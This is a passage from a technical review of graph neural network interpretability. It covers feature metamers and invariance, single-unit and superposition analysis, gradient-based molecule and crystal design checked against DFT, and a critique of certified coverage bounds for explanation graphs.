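where μ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature in the reference graph, and ε is standard normal noise. Most of the datasets have yes-or-no features, so the program squeezes the numbers through a sigmoid, P = σ(s·x_soft), with s setting its slope. It then sets the largest entries to 1 and the rest to 0. The share of 1s, ρ, starts at the reference's own share. Xu and colleagues call ρ learnable, but their formulas pass no gradient to it, so as written it stays fixed.

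Setting the largest entries to 1 has no useful gradient. The program therefore uses a straight-through estimator:

X′ = P + [X_hard − P],

where the brackets mark a quantity that the program treats as constant when it computes the gradient. The two P's cancel in the forward pass, so the network receives only 0s and 1s. In the backward pass, the gradient flows through P as if the network had received the soft values. GNNInterpreter's relaxation, by contrast, gives the network fractional values. The straight-through estimator avoids those, but its gradient belongs to a slightly different function and can point the wrong way.

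For example, take one node with three features, of which one may be 1. The layer computes h = x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃, and the reference has only the third feature, so h = 3. With s = 1 and a step size of 2, one step looks like this:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value at the start | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| P | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Hard value | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of L at the hard values | −0.44 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
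| Gradient passed to the soft value | −0.11 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Soft value after the step | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| New hard value | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The activation rises from 1 to 3, and the loss falls from 0.44 to 0. The result is a metamer because it has the second feature instead of the third. The layer responds to those two features in the same way, so only the starting noise determined which one appeared.

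For edges, the program applies the same procedure to a random symmetric table. For features, Xu and colleagues also add a penalty proportional to the average of P(1 − P), which is meant to keep P from settling at 0 or 1 too early. But P(1 − P) is largest at P = 0.5, so minimizing it pushes P toward 0 or 1.

### Same labels, different features

Xu and colleagues tested six GNN architectures on five datasets, matching the activations of the first layer. In Cora, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and 1,433 yes-or-no features record which words a paper contains. CiteSeer and PubMed are also citation networks. In Squirrel and Chameleon, neighboring nodes often have different labels. Each cell gives the cosine similarity between the metamer's features and the original ones, followed by the share of nodes whose predicted label stayed the same, both as percentages.

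| Network | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 11 / 96 | 8 / 96 | 22 / 99.9 | 5 / 84 | 8 / 89 |
| ChebNet | 15 / 96 | 11 / 95 | 24 / 99.9 | 5 / 86 | 10 / 92 |
| GraphSAGE | 13 / 96 | 10 / 95 | 21 / 99.9 | 6 / 89 | 5 / 91 |
| GIN | 10 / 97 | 9 / 96 | 19 / 99.8 | 2 / 91 | 2 / 88 |
| GAT | 15 / 95 | 13 / 94 | 42 / 99.9 | 32 / 82 | 19 / 86 |
| Graphormer | 15 / 95 | 14 / 93 | 43 / 99.8 | 46 / 83 | 20 / 86 |

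For the graph convolutional network (GCN) on Cora, the cosine similarity is 11 percent. If both tables contain the same number of 1s, this is the share of 1s they have in common, so about one in nine of the original words remains.

Some of that overlap probably comes from the starting noise. A word that occurs in a quarter of the papers starts above 0.5 in 28 percent of draws, while a word that occurs in 1 percent of them almost never does. The first hard values are therefore more likely to include common words, which many real papers also contain. Xu and colleagues don't report the similarity of the starting features, so it is unclear how much the search added to the overlap.

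Features enter the network only through the first layer, and the edges are unchanged, so a perfect match at that layer would make every later layer and every label match too. The 96 percent label agreement is therefore mainly evidence that the search nearly succeeded, not a separate finding. Agreement is almost complete on PubMed, which has continuous features that are easier to optimize.

### How much follows from a narrow layer

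Suppose a layer turns d inputs into m outputs, and let r be the rank of its Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. Then there are d − r independent directions in which a small change to the input leaves the output nearly unchanged. The rank cannot exceed m. Xu and colleagues don't state the layer width behind their main results, but they tested widths of 16, 32 and 64 in a separate experiment. For Cora, with d = 1,433, these give:

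| Layer width | Smallest possible d − r | Share of all directions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,417 | 98.9% |
| 32 | 1,401 | 97.8% |
| 64 | 1,369 | 95.5% |

The same minimum applies to an untrained network, so most of the invariance follows from the layer being narrow. Training determines which directions of input change leave the layer's activations unchanged. The calculation applies to small, continuous changes, so it does not guarantee that a metamer made of 0s and 1s exists, but the search evidently came close to finding one.

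Xu and colleagues conclude that GNNs are more invariant than human intuition would allow. But they used cosine similarity as a substitute for human judgment and tested no people. Replacing every word in a paper with a synonym would reduce the similarity to 0, yet a good classifier should still give the paper the same label.

### Depth, width and adversarial training

To compare networks, Xu and colleagues combine the feature similarity S and the label agreement M into a consistency score,

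SM + (1 − S)(1 − M),

which is high if both are high or both are low. They treat a low score as a sign of too much invariance. But a failed search also raises the score. The GCN scores 19 percent on Squirrel and 14 percent on Cora, although its Squirrel metamers resemble the originals less, because more of their labels changed.

In networks with four layers, the score fell as the target moved from the first layer to the third. This is expected, because a later layer cannot recover a difference that an earlier one has removed. In a GAT on PubMed, the activations still matched by 98.71 percent while the features differed more from the originals, so the search did work in that case.

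The score rose with layer width, but going from 16 to 64 units reduces the minimum number of ignored directions by only 3 percent, which can hardly explain the improvement. The wider layers gave the search four times as many activations to match, so it may have matched them less well. Residual connections, a smoother activation function and adversarial training (training on inputs altered to mislead the network) also raised the score, with adversarial training giving the steadiest gains.

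Xu and colleagues retrained the networks on one another's PubMed metamers and tested them on the original data. Accuracy was 71 to 78 percent, compared with 76 to 78 percent after training on the original features. The unchanged citations may have helped, but the metamers must have kept much of the useful information.

### Do structural metamers exist?

When Xu and colleagues instead changed the edges of the input graphs for a GCN and a ChebNet, the structural similarity to the originals was nearly 100 percent, but only about 80 percent of the labels stayed the same. They infer that even small structural changes alter the activations, and that these models have no structural metamers.

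A search that finds no metamer doesn't prove that none exists. Xu and colleagues report no activation match for these graphs, and the search would count as a failure under Feather and colleagues' criteria because so many labels changed.

The labels could also change even if the first layer's activations match perfectly. Suppose papers 1 and 2 have the same words and the same number of citations, and so do papers 3 and 4. Replacing the edges 1–3 and 2–4 with 1–4 and 2–3 gives every paper the same neighboring words as before, so the first layer's output is identical. But papers 3 and 4 may have different neighbors elsewhere, so their vectors after the first layer may differ. The second layer passes these vectors along the new edges, which may change the labels.

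The similarity measure is also coarse. The Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel labels each node with its degree, repeatedly extends each label with the labels of the node's neighbors, and compares how often each label occurs in the two graphs, ignoring node features. If the search kept the overall pattern of citations but connected different papers, the similarity would be 100 percent even though most papers had new neighbors. The changes that Xu and colleagues call small may therefore have been large.

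The claim does not hold in general. As in the XGNN test on cyclic graphs, message passing cannot distinguish rings of different sizes if all their nodes have the same features. A ring of six such nodes and two separate triangles are therefore structural metamers in every layer. It is still unknown whether close structural metamers exist for a graph like Cora, where few papers have the same words.

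### Leftovers of the starting graph

Any optimized graph may contain values left over from the starting graph, like the isolated node's feature in the four-node example. They can remain even where the gradient is not 0. Suppose an output depends only on the sum of two features, which start at 0.9 and 0.1, and the search has to raise the sum to 2. Both features have the same gradient, so each rises by 0.5, to 1.4 and 0.6. The difference of 0.8 between them comes from their starting values and has nothing to do with the network.

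In a linear layer, gradient steps never change the input directions that the layer ignores. With continuous features and a layer width of 16, a search on Cora could change each node's features in at most 16 independent directions, and the other 1,417 would keep their starting noise.

Experiments with images show how visible such leftovers can be. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) changed random images until a network represented them much as it represented given photographs, then asked people whether each result looked more like the photograph or the starting image. People chose the photograph 0.17 percent of the time for a standard network trained on small photographs, and 96 percent of the time for the same architecture after adversarial training. The result also depended on the regularizer. One that favored smooth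 images brought out some of the photograph's colors even with a standard network, and one that rewarded differences from the photograph hid the resemblance even with an adversarially trained network.

This is less of a problem in the first layer for explanation graphs of molecules, because each atom in MUTAG has only seven features. But a search over 20 atoms adjusts 190 edges and 140 feature values to raise a single class score. At each step, at least 329 of the 330 independent directions have no immediate effect on that score. The search may still move along many of them before it ends, because the direction that raises the score changes as the graph does.

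An atom or edge that appears in the results from every random start is unlikely to be a leftover. One that appears only sometimes could be a leftover or part of an alternative pattern, like the star and the triangle in the four-node example. To tell these apart, a researcher can remove the atom or edge and check whether the class score changes.

### What single hidden units respond to

The same search can target one hidden unit instead of a whole layer or a class, as Erhan and colleagues did with images. For GNNs, the main study of single units looks for descriptions in real graphs instead. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, record the nodes at which a unit is active and search for the best matching description. They build the descriptions from simple statements, such as "is oxygen" or "is next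 to nitrogen", joined by "and", "or" and "not". If A is the set of active nodes and C the set that fits the description, the score is

(|A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|) × (activation inside C / total activation).

Suppose a description fits four atoms. The unit is active with strength 2 at three of them, and with strength 1 at one atom the description doesn't fit. The score is then 3/5 × 6/7 = 0.51.

On MUTAG, one unit matched nitro groups with a score of 0.93, and at least two others detected nearly the same thing. Other units responded to carbon rings, and these generally had larger weights in the final prediction. This is evidence that a MUTAG classifier can rely on rings as well as nitro groups. The generated graphs left that uncertain, and when Xuanyuan and colleagues ran XGNN for the mutagenic class, its graphs showed no carbon rings. The larger weights are not conclusive, though, because a unit's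 effect also depends on how strongly it is active.

On IMDB-Binary, whose graphs belong to action or romance films, almost all the active units responded to a node's degree. A unit active at nodes with up to seven neighbors indicated action, while one active at nodes with up to five indicated romance. A single picture of either class would probably not show such a small difference.

Many units had no good description. On MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, scores clustered around 0.5, even for the most important units. Scores also fell with longer training. Two MUTAG networks trained for 100 and 400 passes through the data had the same test accuracy, but the units of the network trained for 100 passes were much easier to describe.

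### Features spread over several units

One reason for the low scores is superposition, in which several features share the same units. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, trained networks to detect two combinations of rings, a triangle with a hexagon and a square with a pentagon. For each ring size, they found the direction in the last message-passing layer that best indicated whether a node was in a ring of that size. The layer had 16 units for four ring sizes, yet at least two of the directions were nearly parallel in 88 percent of GCNs, 64 percent of GATs and 44 percent of GINs. Triangles often shared a direction with squares, and pentagons with hexagons. Maximizing one of these units might therefore produce a triangle from one starting graph and a square from another. Replacing average pooling with maximum pooling reduced the overlap but did not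 remove it.

Groups of units may therefore be better targets. Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, look for sets of units that are active together at a node in graphs of one predicted class, and favor sets that would rarely be active together by chance. They then use graph patterns to describe the nodes where these sets are active. *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025) instead trains small classifiers, called probes, to read concepts from a particle-physics GNN after each message-passing step. The probes could identify particle tracks after about two steps, and no concept became harder to read in later steps.

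The clearest comparison between single units and combinations of units comes from GraphCast, a weather-forecasting GNN that represents each of its 40,962 nodes by 512 numbers. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder to approximate each node's vector as a sum of at most 32 patterns from a learned collection of 4,096. They then measured how well each unit and each pattern detected tropical cyclones by F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection. The best unit scored 0.01 and the best pattern 0.48.

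A pattern can follow cyclones without affecting the forecast, so MacMillan and Ouellette also changed the pattern's strength while GraphCast was running. Strengthening it made the predicted Hurricane Ida more intense, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The storm kept roughly the same path, and its winds and pressure stayed physically consistent except at the largest increase. This is stronger evidence than a matching description because it shows that GraphCast uses the pattern in its forecast.

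## Molecules: checking optimized graphs against physical calculation

Even if a classifier gives a generated molecule a 99.99 percent probability of being mutagenic, someone would have to synthesize it and test it on bacteria to confirm this, as chemists did for the compounds in MUTAG. Some other properties are easier to check because a computer can calculate them from the molecule's structure. A researcher can then compare the network's prediction for an optimized graph with the independently calculated value.

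Therrien and colleagues made this comparison for the energy gap, the difference in energy between a molecule's highest occupied orbital and its lowest empty one. They trained a GNN on QM9, a dataset of about 130,000 small molecules. The gaps in QM9 come from density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximate method for calculating how electrons behave. On test molecules from QM9, the GNN was off by 0.12 electronvolts (eV) on average. They then held the GNN's weights fixed and used gradients to change graphs until the predicted gap reached a chosen value.

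The idea goes back at least to 2020, when Shen, Krenn and colleagues applied it to text instead of graphs in *Deep Molecular Dreaming*. They wrote molecules in SELFIES, a notation in which every string stands for a valid molecule, and used an ordinary four-layer network to predict logP, a measure of lipophilicity. Starting from 10,000 small molecules with an average logP of 0.36, they aimed for 3 and −3 and reached averages of 1.52 and −0.29. The search often added nitrogen atoms to lower logP, so they inferred that the network associates nitrogen with low logP.

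### How the search enforces valence

In their 2024 preprint, Therrien and colleagues use an adjacency matrix of bond orders: 1 for a single bond, 2 for a double bond and 3 for a triple bond. The program stores an adjustable number w for each pair of atoms and repeats these steps:

1. Square each w and enter the result at both a_ij and a_ji. Squaring prevents negative bonds, and the double entry keeps the matrix symmetric.
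2. Round each entry with the sloped rounding function.
3. Add up each atom's bond orders and assign its element from the total: 1 for hydrogen or fluorine, 2 for oxygen, 3 for nitrogen and 4 for carbon. Another adjustable number decides between hydrogen and fluorine.
4. Run the GNN, compute the loss and adjust the numbers to reduce it.
5. Reverse increases that leave an atom with more than four bonds.

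The search starts from random numbers or from a QM9 molecule with a little noise added. The noise matters because the slope of w² is 2w, so a missing bond with w at exactly 0 would have no gradient and could never form.

Hydrogen cyanide shows how the valence rule works. Suppose the rounding slope is 0.1 and one gradient step strengthens two of the three possible bonds:

| Pair | w before | Bond order before | w after | Bond order after |
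|---|---|---|---|---|
| H–C | 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.25 | 1.956 |
| C–N | 1.7 | 2.989 | 1.7 | 2.989 |
| H–N | 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.8 | 0.964 |

The carbon atom's bond orders now add up to 4.945, above the program's cutoff of 4.5, so the program returns w for the H–C bond to 1.0. It can keep the new H–N bond, which brings the total to only 3.953 at the nitrogen atom and 1.964 at the hydrogen atom. But these totals match carbon and oxygen, so the nitrogen becomes carbon and the hydrogen becomes oxygen. The result is a ring of one oxygen and two carbons, with a triple bond between the carbons. Every atom has the right number of bonds, but such a small ring with a triple bond is too strained to be a stable molecule.

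Random starting numbers usually give some atoms too many bonds from the outset, and step 5 cannot correct that. The loss therefore includes a penalty for valence:

L = (λ₁E_gap² + λ₂E_valence² + λ₃E_composition²) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃).

E_gap is the distance between the predicted gap and the target. E_valence adds up the bond orders at atoms that exceed the valence limit. E_composition measures how far the mix of elements is from the QM9 average, and it keeps the search near molecules that the GNN predicts well. Its printed formula adds signed differences, which always cancel to 0, so this is presumably a mistake.

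The search stops when the predicted gap is within 0.01 eV of the target. If the graph is in several pieces, the program keeps the largest piece and runs the GNN on it again. If the new prediction has moved away from the target, the program adds noise and continues. Atoms without bonds count as absent, so this method cannot leave an isolated atom like the one in the four-node example.

XGNN puts its hand-written rules in the reward, whereas the program here builds most of its rules into how it constructs the graph. This makes them reliable but restrictive. In the usual notation, the nitrogen in a nitro group has bond orders that add up to 4, and one of the oxygens has only a single bond. The program would turn that nitrogen into carbon and that oxygen into hydrogen or fluorine, so it could never show that a network responds to nitro groups.

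*InversionGNN* (2025) instead represents a molecule as a tree of ready-made substructures. It uses gradients to guide which substructures to add, delete or replace, so it does not have to assemble a ring bond by bond.

### Predicted and calculated gaps

Therrien and colleagues chose target gaps of 4.1, 6.8 and 9.3 eV, which are the first percentile, the median and the 99th percentile of the gaps in QM9. They generated 100 molecules for each target and calculated the gaps with DFT, using settings close to those behind the QM9 data. For comparison, they ran JANUS, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters molecules and keeps the best ones. Each cell gives the share of molecules with a calculated gap within 0.5 eV of the target, followed by the average distance from the target in eV.

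| Method | 4.1 eV | 6.8 eV | 9.3 eV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random QM9 molecules | 3.4% | 24% | 6.0% |
| Gradient search from QM9 molecules | 46% / 0.81 | 50% / 0.83 | 34% / 0.83 |
| Gradient search from random graphs | 38% / 0.87 | 38% / 0.98 | 32% / 0.96 |
| JANUS, guided by the GNN | 36% / 1.05 | 46% / 0.80 | 37% / 1.24 |
| JANUS, guided by DFT | 12% / 0.96 | 11% / 0.92 | 5% / 1.28 |

The gradient search hit the targets much more often than random draws from QM9, even when it started from random graphs. But the GNN had predicted a gap within 0.01 eV of the target for every molecule the search produced, so the GNN's average error on these molecules was about 0.8 eV, nearly seven times its error on the test set.

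Gradient ascent is not the main cause of these errors, because JANUS had errors of a similar size when it used the same GNN without gradients. Any search for an extreme prediction tends to select candidates the network is wrong about. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates have a gap near 9.3 eV, and the GNN identifies all of them but also wrongly predicts such a gap for 1 percent of the others. A search that accepts every candidate with that prediction then returns 100 correct molecules and 99 wrong ones.

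JANUS with DFT had low hit rates partly because it was limited to 24 hours of computing, enough for 197 to 484 calculations per target. The other searches used a GNN trained on more than 100,000 earlier calculations. Therrien and colleagues also replaced any molecule for which their software could not find a three-dimensional shape, so the hit rates exclude some of the least realistic graphs.

The generated molecules varied widely. Therrien and colleagues measured diversity on a scale from 0, for molecules made of the same small fragments, to 1, for molecules with no fragments in common. For the 4.1 eV target, hits from the gradient search from QM9 molecules scored 0.91, and hits from JANUS with the GNN scored 0.86. The 9.3 eV target allowed less variety, and only 65 of the 100 molecules were distinct. As in the four-node example, very different graphs can produce the same prediction.

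A second experiment generated molecules with logP values in a target range. The formula for logP assigns each atom to one of 69 classes and adds up the fixed contributions of those classes. The GNN learned to assign the classes. Of the 1,000 molecules generated for each target range, 43.5 percent hit the target when it was −2.5 to −2, and 14.4 percent when it was 5 to 5.5. A single misclassified atom can explain a miss. Contributions from carbon atoms range from −0.82 to 0.54, so confusing the two extreme classes shifts the prediction by 1.36, more than twice the width of the target range.

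The molecule-design program that inspired XGNN scored higher, at 85.5 and 54.7 percent, but it had direct access to the formula. Its molecules for the lower range had a diversity of 0.39, compared with 0.93 for the gradient search. This supports the concern that reinforcement learning may settle on a few similar graphs.

### A wrong network or a wrong explanation

Many of the molecules with the largest errors contained two oxygen atoms bonded to each other. For a group of these, the GNN predicted gaps of around 9.3 eV, while DFT gave about 8 eV. The molecules would disappoint a chemist who took them as designs, but they are accurate explanations of the GNN because it does predict 9.3 eV for them. The comparison with DFT also reveals a weakness that the GNN's low average error on QM9 had hidden.

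An explanation can also misrepresent the network, which we can detect by comparing the GNN's predictions before and after rounding the bond orders to whole numbers. Suppose a search ends with bond orders such as 0.98 and a predicted gap of 9.30 eV. With the bond orders set to exactly 1, the GNN predicts 9.10 eV, and DFT gives 8.00 eV. The first difference, 0.20 eV, comes from the fractional bonds, so the search slightly misrepresented the GNN's response to the real molecule. The remaining 1.10 eV is the GNN's error. For a class probability, we can measure only the first kind of difference, because there is no independent value to compare the prediction with.

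Agreement with DFT does not prove that an explanation is right, either, because the GNN may rely on a feature that only occurs alongside the real cause. Even the claim that oxygen–oxygen bonds lead to wrong predictions by this GNN needs a further test, such as replacing the bond in otherwise identical molecules and comparing the changes in the predicted and calculated gaps.

DFT is also an approximation, and it can disagree with experiment. In *Interpolation and differentiation of alchemical degrees of freedom*, Nam, Peng and Gómez-Bombarelli (2024) used a GNN that predicts the energy of crystals. For one family of mixed crystals, it gave a unit cell that was much too long in one direction. They attribute the error to the GNN itself, and suspect that it came from the DFT method used to produce the training data. A check against the same DFT method would probably have missed it. The GNN still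 predicted correctly which mixture has the shortest cell.

Their method also gives fractional atoms a physical meaning. To represent a salt whose metal is 20 percent lithium, 30 percent sodium and 50 percent potassium, the program puts three weighted atoms at each metal site. It multiplies their messages to the chlorine atoms and their energy contributions by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the GNN's output is identical to its output for the ordinary crystal. Nam and colleagues used the gradient with respect to such weights to find mixtures that would fit on a gallium nitride surface. A scan over many compositions gave similar answers.

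### Crystals: from the prediction to DFT

*Adaptable Method for Crystal Design across Diverse Constraints and Objectives* (Fujii, Ushiku and colleagues, 2024) optimizes a crystal's elements, atomic positions and cell dimensions through fixed property predictors. A mask at each site allows only elements with suitable charges. For example, a perovskite has the formula ABX₃, so its A, B and X sites can have charges of +2, +4 and −2, which add up to 2 + 4 − 3 × 2 = 0.

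None of the searches from random structures succeeded in a test that required a certain band gap (the crystal counterpart of a molecule's energy gap), a low energy and no net charge. Starting from known crystals raised the success rate to 7 percent. The masks raised it to 42 percent, and random changes during the search raised it to 67 percent. But the same network that guided the searches also evaluated whether they succeeded.

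DFT gave a much less favorable result. Fujii and colleagues used a GNN as the predictor to generate 512 crystals for each of five target band gaps, and only 4 to 10 percent had a calculated gap within 0.2 eV of the target. MatterGen, a generative model trained on about ten times as many crystals, achieved 6 to 7 percent. Fujii and colleagues point to the GNN's usual error of about 0.2 eV, a mismatch of about 0.1 eV between its training data and their DFT calculations, and the many unstable crystals they generated, since such crystals are rare in the training data. The first two causes cannot account for most of the misses, because if those errors followed a bell curve, about half of the crystals predicted to be on target would still have been within 0.2 eV.

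Part of the difference between the GNN's prediction and the DFT value may also come from changes to the crystal rather than GNN error. Before computing the band gap, the DFT program relaxed each structure, moving its atoms to lower-energy positions, so the calculated value may belong to a slightly different crystal from the one the GNN evaluated. Running the GNN on the relaxed crystal as well would separate the two effects. *PropMolFlow* (2025), which generates molecules by flow matching, makes this kind of comparison by testing its property predictor against DFT on molecules before and after relaxation.

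### When the check is another network

For some properties, even the calculation is too difficult or slow. *DBMol* (Qin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) designs molecules to bind to a particular site on a protein. It starts from a simple molecule, such as a chain of carbon atoms, and optimizes a relaxed graph through Boltz-2, a network that predicts how molecules and proteins fit together. Rounding the result directly almost always gives an invalid molecule, so a flow-matching model repairs it.

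By Boltz-2's predictions, 47 percent of the molecules succeeded, compared with 13 percent of molecules generated without any information about the protein. A variant of the objective raised the success rate to 69 percent. But the variant did worse when Qin and colleagues evaluated the molecules with AlphaFold 3, on a measure that the search did not optimize. Its molecules made contact with 46 percent of the binding site on average, compared with 51 percent for the original objective.

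This check is weaker than a DFT calculation, because two networks trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. The designed molecules and the others also had similar success rates on AlphaFold 3's main measure, at 92 and 89 percent. Qin and colleagues did not test any of the molecules in a laboratory.

### Using the errors to improve the network

Therrien and colleagues suggest retraining their GNN on molecules with oxygen–oxygen bonds. In *Active Learning Enables Generation of Molecules that Advance the Known Pareto Front*, Antoniuk, Li and colleagues make such corrections routinely. They calculate the properties and stability of each batch of generated molecules with DFT and use the results to improve their predictors. They blame failed molecule design both on the programs that generate molecules and on predictors that do poorly on unfamiliar ones.

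One can also search for errors directly, as Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025) do in *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks* for networks that predict the forces between atoms. They calibrate the network's uncertainty estimate against its real errors, then move the atoms until the expected error reaches a chosen size. Adding these structures to the training data gave stable simulations of liquid water with hundreds of training structures, where earlier work had typically needed thousands. Retraining changes the network, so explanation graphs made beforehand may no longer describe it.

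## Certified evaluation: how much of a class do the generated graphs cover?

A researcher can compare a predicted energy gap with a DFT calculation, but no calculation gives the correct explanation graph for a class. *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Saha and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) instead compares a set of explanation graphs with the real graphs in the class. It measures how many of the real graphs lie close to at least one explanation graph in the network's embedding space, and uses this to derive an upper limit on how much the explanations leave out. The measurements are informative, but the limit guarantees much less than the word "certified" suggests.

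### Why the usual tests do not work

Most methods search for graphs with a high class probability, so that probability is a poor way to rank their explanation graphs. A high average can also hide a set of graphs that all show the same pattern. In this failure, called mode collapse, a method produces variations of one pattern although the classifier relies on several. For example, a method might produce ten stars for the four-node network. Saha and Bandyopadhyay had already raised this problem in their earlier *Graphon-Explainer* (2024).

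The usual test of an explanation for a single prediction is to delete the explanation from the graph and run the network again. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes two such measures. Fidelity+ is the average drop in the probability of the correct class after removing the important parts, and Fidelity− is the average drop after keeping only those parts. Suppose a network gives a molecule's correct class a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.30 without the nitro group and to 0.90 with only the nitro group. The drops are 0.65 and 0.05, which suggests that the nitro group is a good explanation.

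A generated graph rarely occurs exactly inside a real one, so there is usually nothing to delete. Even if it does, a program has to find it in every graph. Liu and colleagues point out that this matching problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. They therefore compared their own explanations with XGNN's only by eye. Yue and colleagues could remove the motifs from their artificial graphs because they knew the correct motifs, which are unknown for most real data.

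### Sufficiency risk

Saha and Bandyopadhyay start from a definition of a sufficient explanation. Let p(G) be the class probability of a graph G that the classifier assigns to class c. (They call it the class score, but their proofs require it to lie between 0 and 1.) The membership M(G) is a code that records which explanation graphs the classifier relies on when it classifies G. The sufficiency risk is the average squared error that remains after predicting p(G) from this code as well as possible:

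SR(M) = E[(p(G) − E[p(G) | M(G)])²].

Suppose half the graphs in a class contain nitro groups and the classifier gives them a probability of 0.9, while the other half contain fused rings and get 0.7. If the explanation set shows both patterns, each graph's code identifies which pattern the classifier used, so its probability can be predicted exactly and the risk is 0. If the set shows neither, all graphs have the same code, so the best prediction for every graph is 0.8. Each prediction is then off by 0.1, and the risk is 0.1² = 0.01.

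One weakness of this definition is that a set can have zero risk without showing every pattern the classifier uses, because sufficiency risk measures only how well the code predicts the classifier's confidence. If the set shows only nitro groups, the code still separates graphs that use the nitro group from graphs that don't, which is enough to predict both probabilities. The risk is again 0, so the set counts as optimal even though it never shows fused rings. The risk is also 0 for any set, however bad, if the classifier gives every graph in the class the same probability.

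### Coverage, Greedy Gain Area and Overlap

Nobody can observe the true membership, so Saha and Bandyopadhyay instead assign each real graph to the explanation graph with the nearest embedding, or to none if that distance exceeds r. Let S_k be the set of real graphs within distance r of explanation graph k. They define three measures for K explanation graphs and n real graphs.

Coverage is the share of real graphs within reach of at least one explanation graph:

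Coverage = |S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_K| / n.

For the Greedy Gain Area (GGA), a program picks the explanation graph that covers the most real graphs, then the one that adds the most to it, and so on. If α_j is the coverage after j picks, then

GGA = (α₁ + … + α_K) / K.

Overlap counts how often explanation graphs cover the same real graphs:

Overlap = (Σ|S_k| − |S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_K|) / |S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_K|.

The following invented example has ten real graphs, three explanation graphs A, B and C, and a radius of 0.5.

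| Real graph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 of | A, C | A | A | A, B | A, B | B | B | C | none | none |
| Distance to the nearest | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The generated graphs cover eight of the ten real graphs, so Coverage is 0.8. The program first picks A, which covers five graphs. B then adds two and C adds one, so the coverage rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.8, and GGA is (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.67. The three sets contain 5, 4 and 2 graphs, or 11 counting repeats, so Overlap is (11 − 8)/8 = 0.375.

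GGA can never exceed Coverage, and the two are equal if the first explanation graph covers everything that the full set covers. Saha and Bandyopadhyay interpret near-equality as a sign of economy when Coverage is high and of mode collapse when it is low. A higher GGA is therefore not always better. If a class has ten equally common patterns and ten explanation graphs show one each, Coverage is 1 and GGA is 0.55. Ten copies of a single graph that covers 60 percent of the class have a higher GGA, 0.6. Overlap distinguishes the two sets, since it is 0 for the ten different graphs and 9, the maximum, for the ten identical ones.

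### The bound and the best radius

To connect Coverage with the risk, Saha and Bandyopadhyay use the steepness of the network's last layers. Let L be a number such that two graphs at distance D in the embedding space never differ in probability by more than LD. A covered graph at distance D from its nearest explanation graph then adds at most L²D² to the average squared error. Each uncovered graph adds at most 1/4 on average, because no quantity between 0 and 1 can have a variance above 1/4. This gives

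SR ≤ L² E[D² · 1{D ≤ r}] + ¼(1 − Coverage),

where 1{D ≤ r} is 1 for covered graphs and 0 for the others.

Covering a graph replaces 1/4 with L²D² in the bound, which lowers the bound only if D is below 1/(2L). The bound is therefore lowest at r = 1/(2L), however the distances are distributed. In the example, L = 1, so this radius is 0.5. The squared distances of the eight covered graphs add up to 0.60, so the bound is 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11.

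Saha and Bandyopadhyay also give a simpler version that replaces every covered distance with the radius:

SR ≤ L²r² · Coverage + ¼(1 − Coverage).

At r = 1/(2L), L²r² is 1/4, so the expression equals 1/4 whether Coverage is 0 or 1. A bound of 1/4 holds for any score between 0 and 1, even without explanation graphs, so Coverage alone guarantees nothing at the recommended radius. Any useful guarantee has to come from the distances. A set that covers all ten graphs at a distance of 0.45 has a bound of 0.20, which is worse than the 0.11 above despite its higher Coverage. For the real datasets, Saha and Bandyopadhyay report Coverage but not the distance term.

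Even the full bound is often too weak to be useful. With two classes, every graph assigned to class c has a probability of at least 0.5 for that class. The variance of these probabilities cannot exceed 0.0625, so neither can the risk, whatever the explanation set. But the uncovered graphs alone raise the bound above 0.0625 whenever Coverage is below 0.75, as it is in half of the results Saha and Bandyopadhyay report for two-class datasets.

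### Where the guarantees fail

The bound applies to the stand-in membership. Saha and Bandyopadhyay's first theorem is meant to extend it to the true membership by proving that the true risk is never larger. The theorem requires that the stand-in give no further information about the probability once the true membership is known. They argue that this holds because the stand-in depends only on embeddings. But the network computes the probability from the same embedding, so the stand-in can easily contain extra information about it.

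To illustrate the problem, suppose the network represents each graph by a single number that is also its class probability, so L = 1. It recognizes every graph in the class by the same motif, but the probability also depends on how much of the graph the motif takes up. Half the graphs in the class have a value of 0.6 and half have 0.9. The explanation set consists of two graphs that contain the motif, one with each value.

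The true membership is constant because the classifier relies on the same motif every time. The best prediction from it is 0.75, and the true risk is 0.15² = 0.0225. The stand-in assigns each real graph to the explanation graph with the same value, which reveals the probability exactly. The stand-in's risk and all distances are therefore 0. The bound is also 0, so the certificate would rule out any risk, although the true risk is 0.0225.

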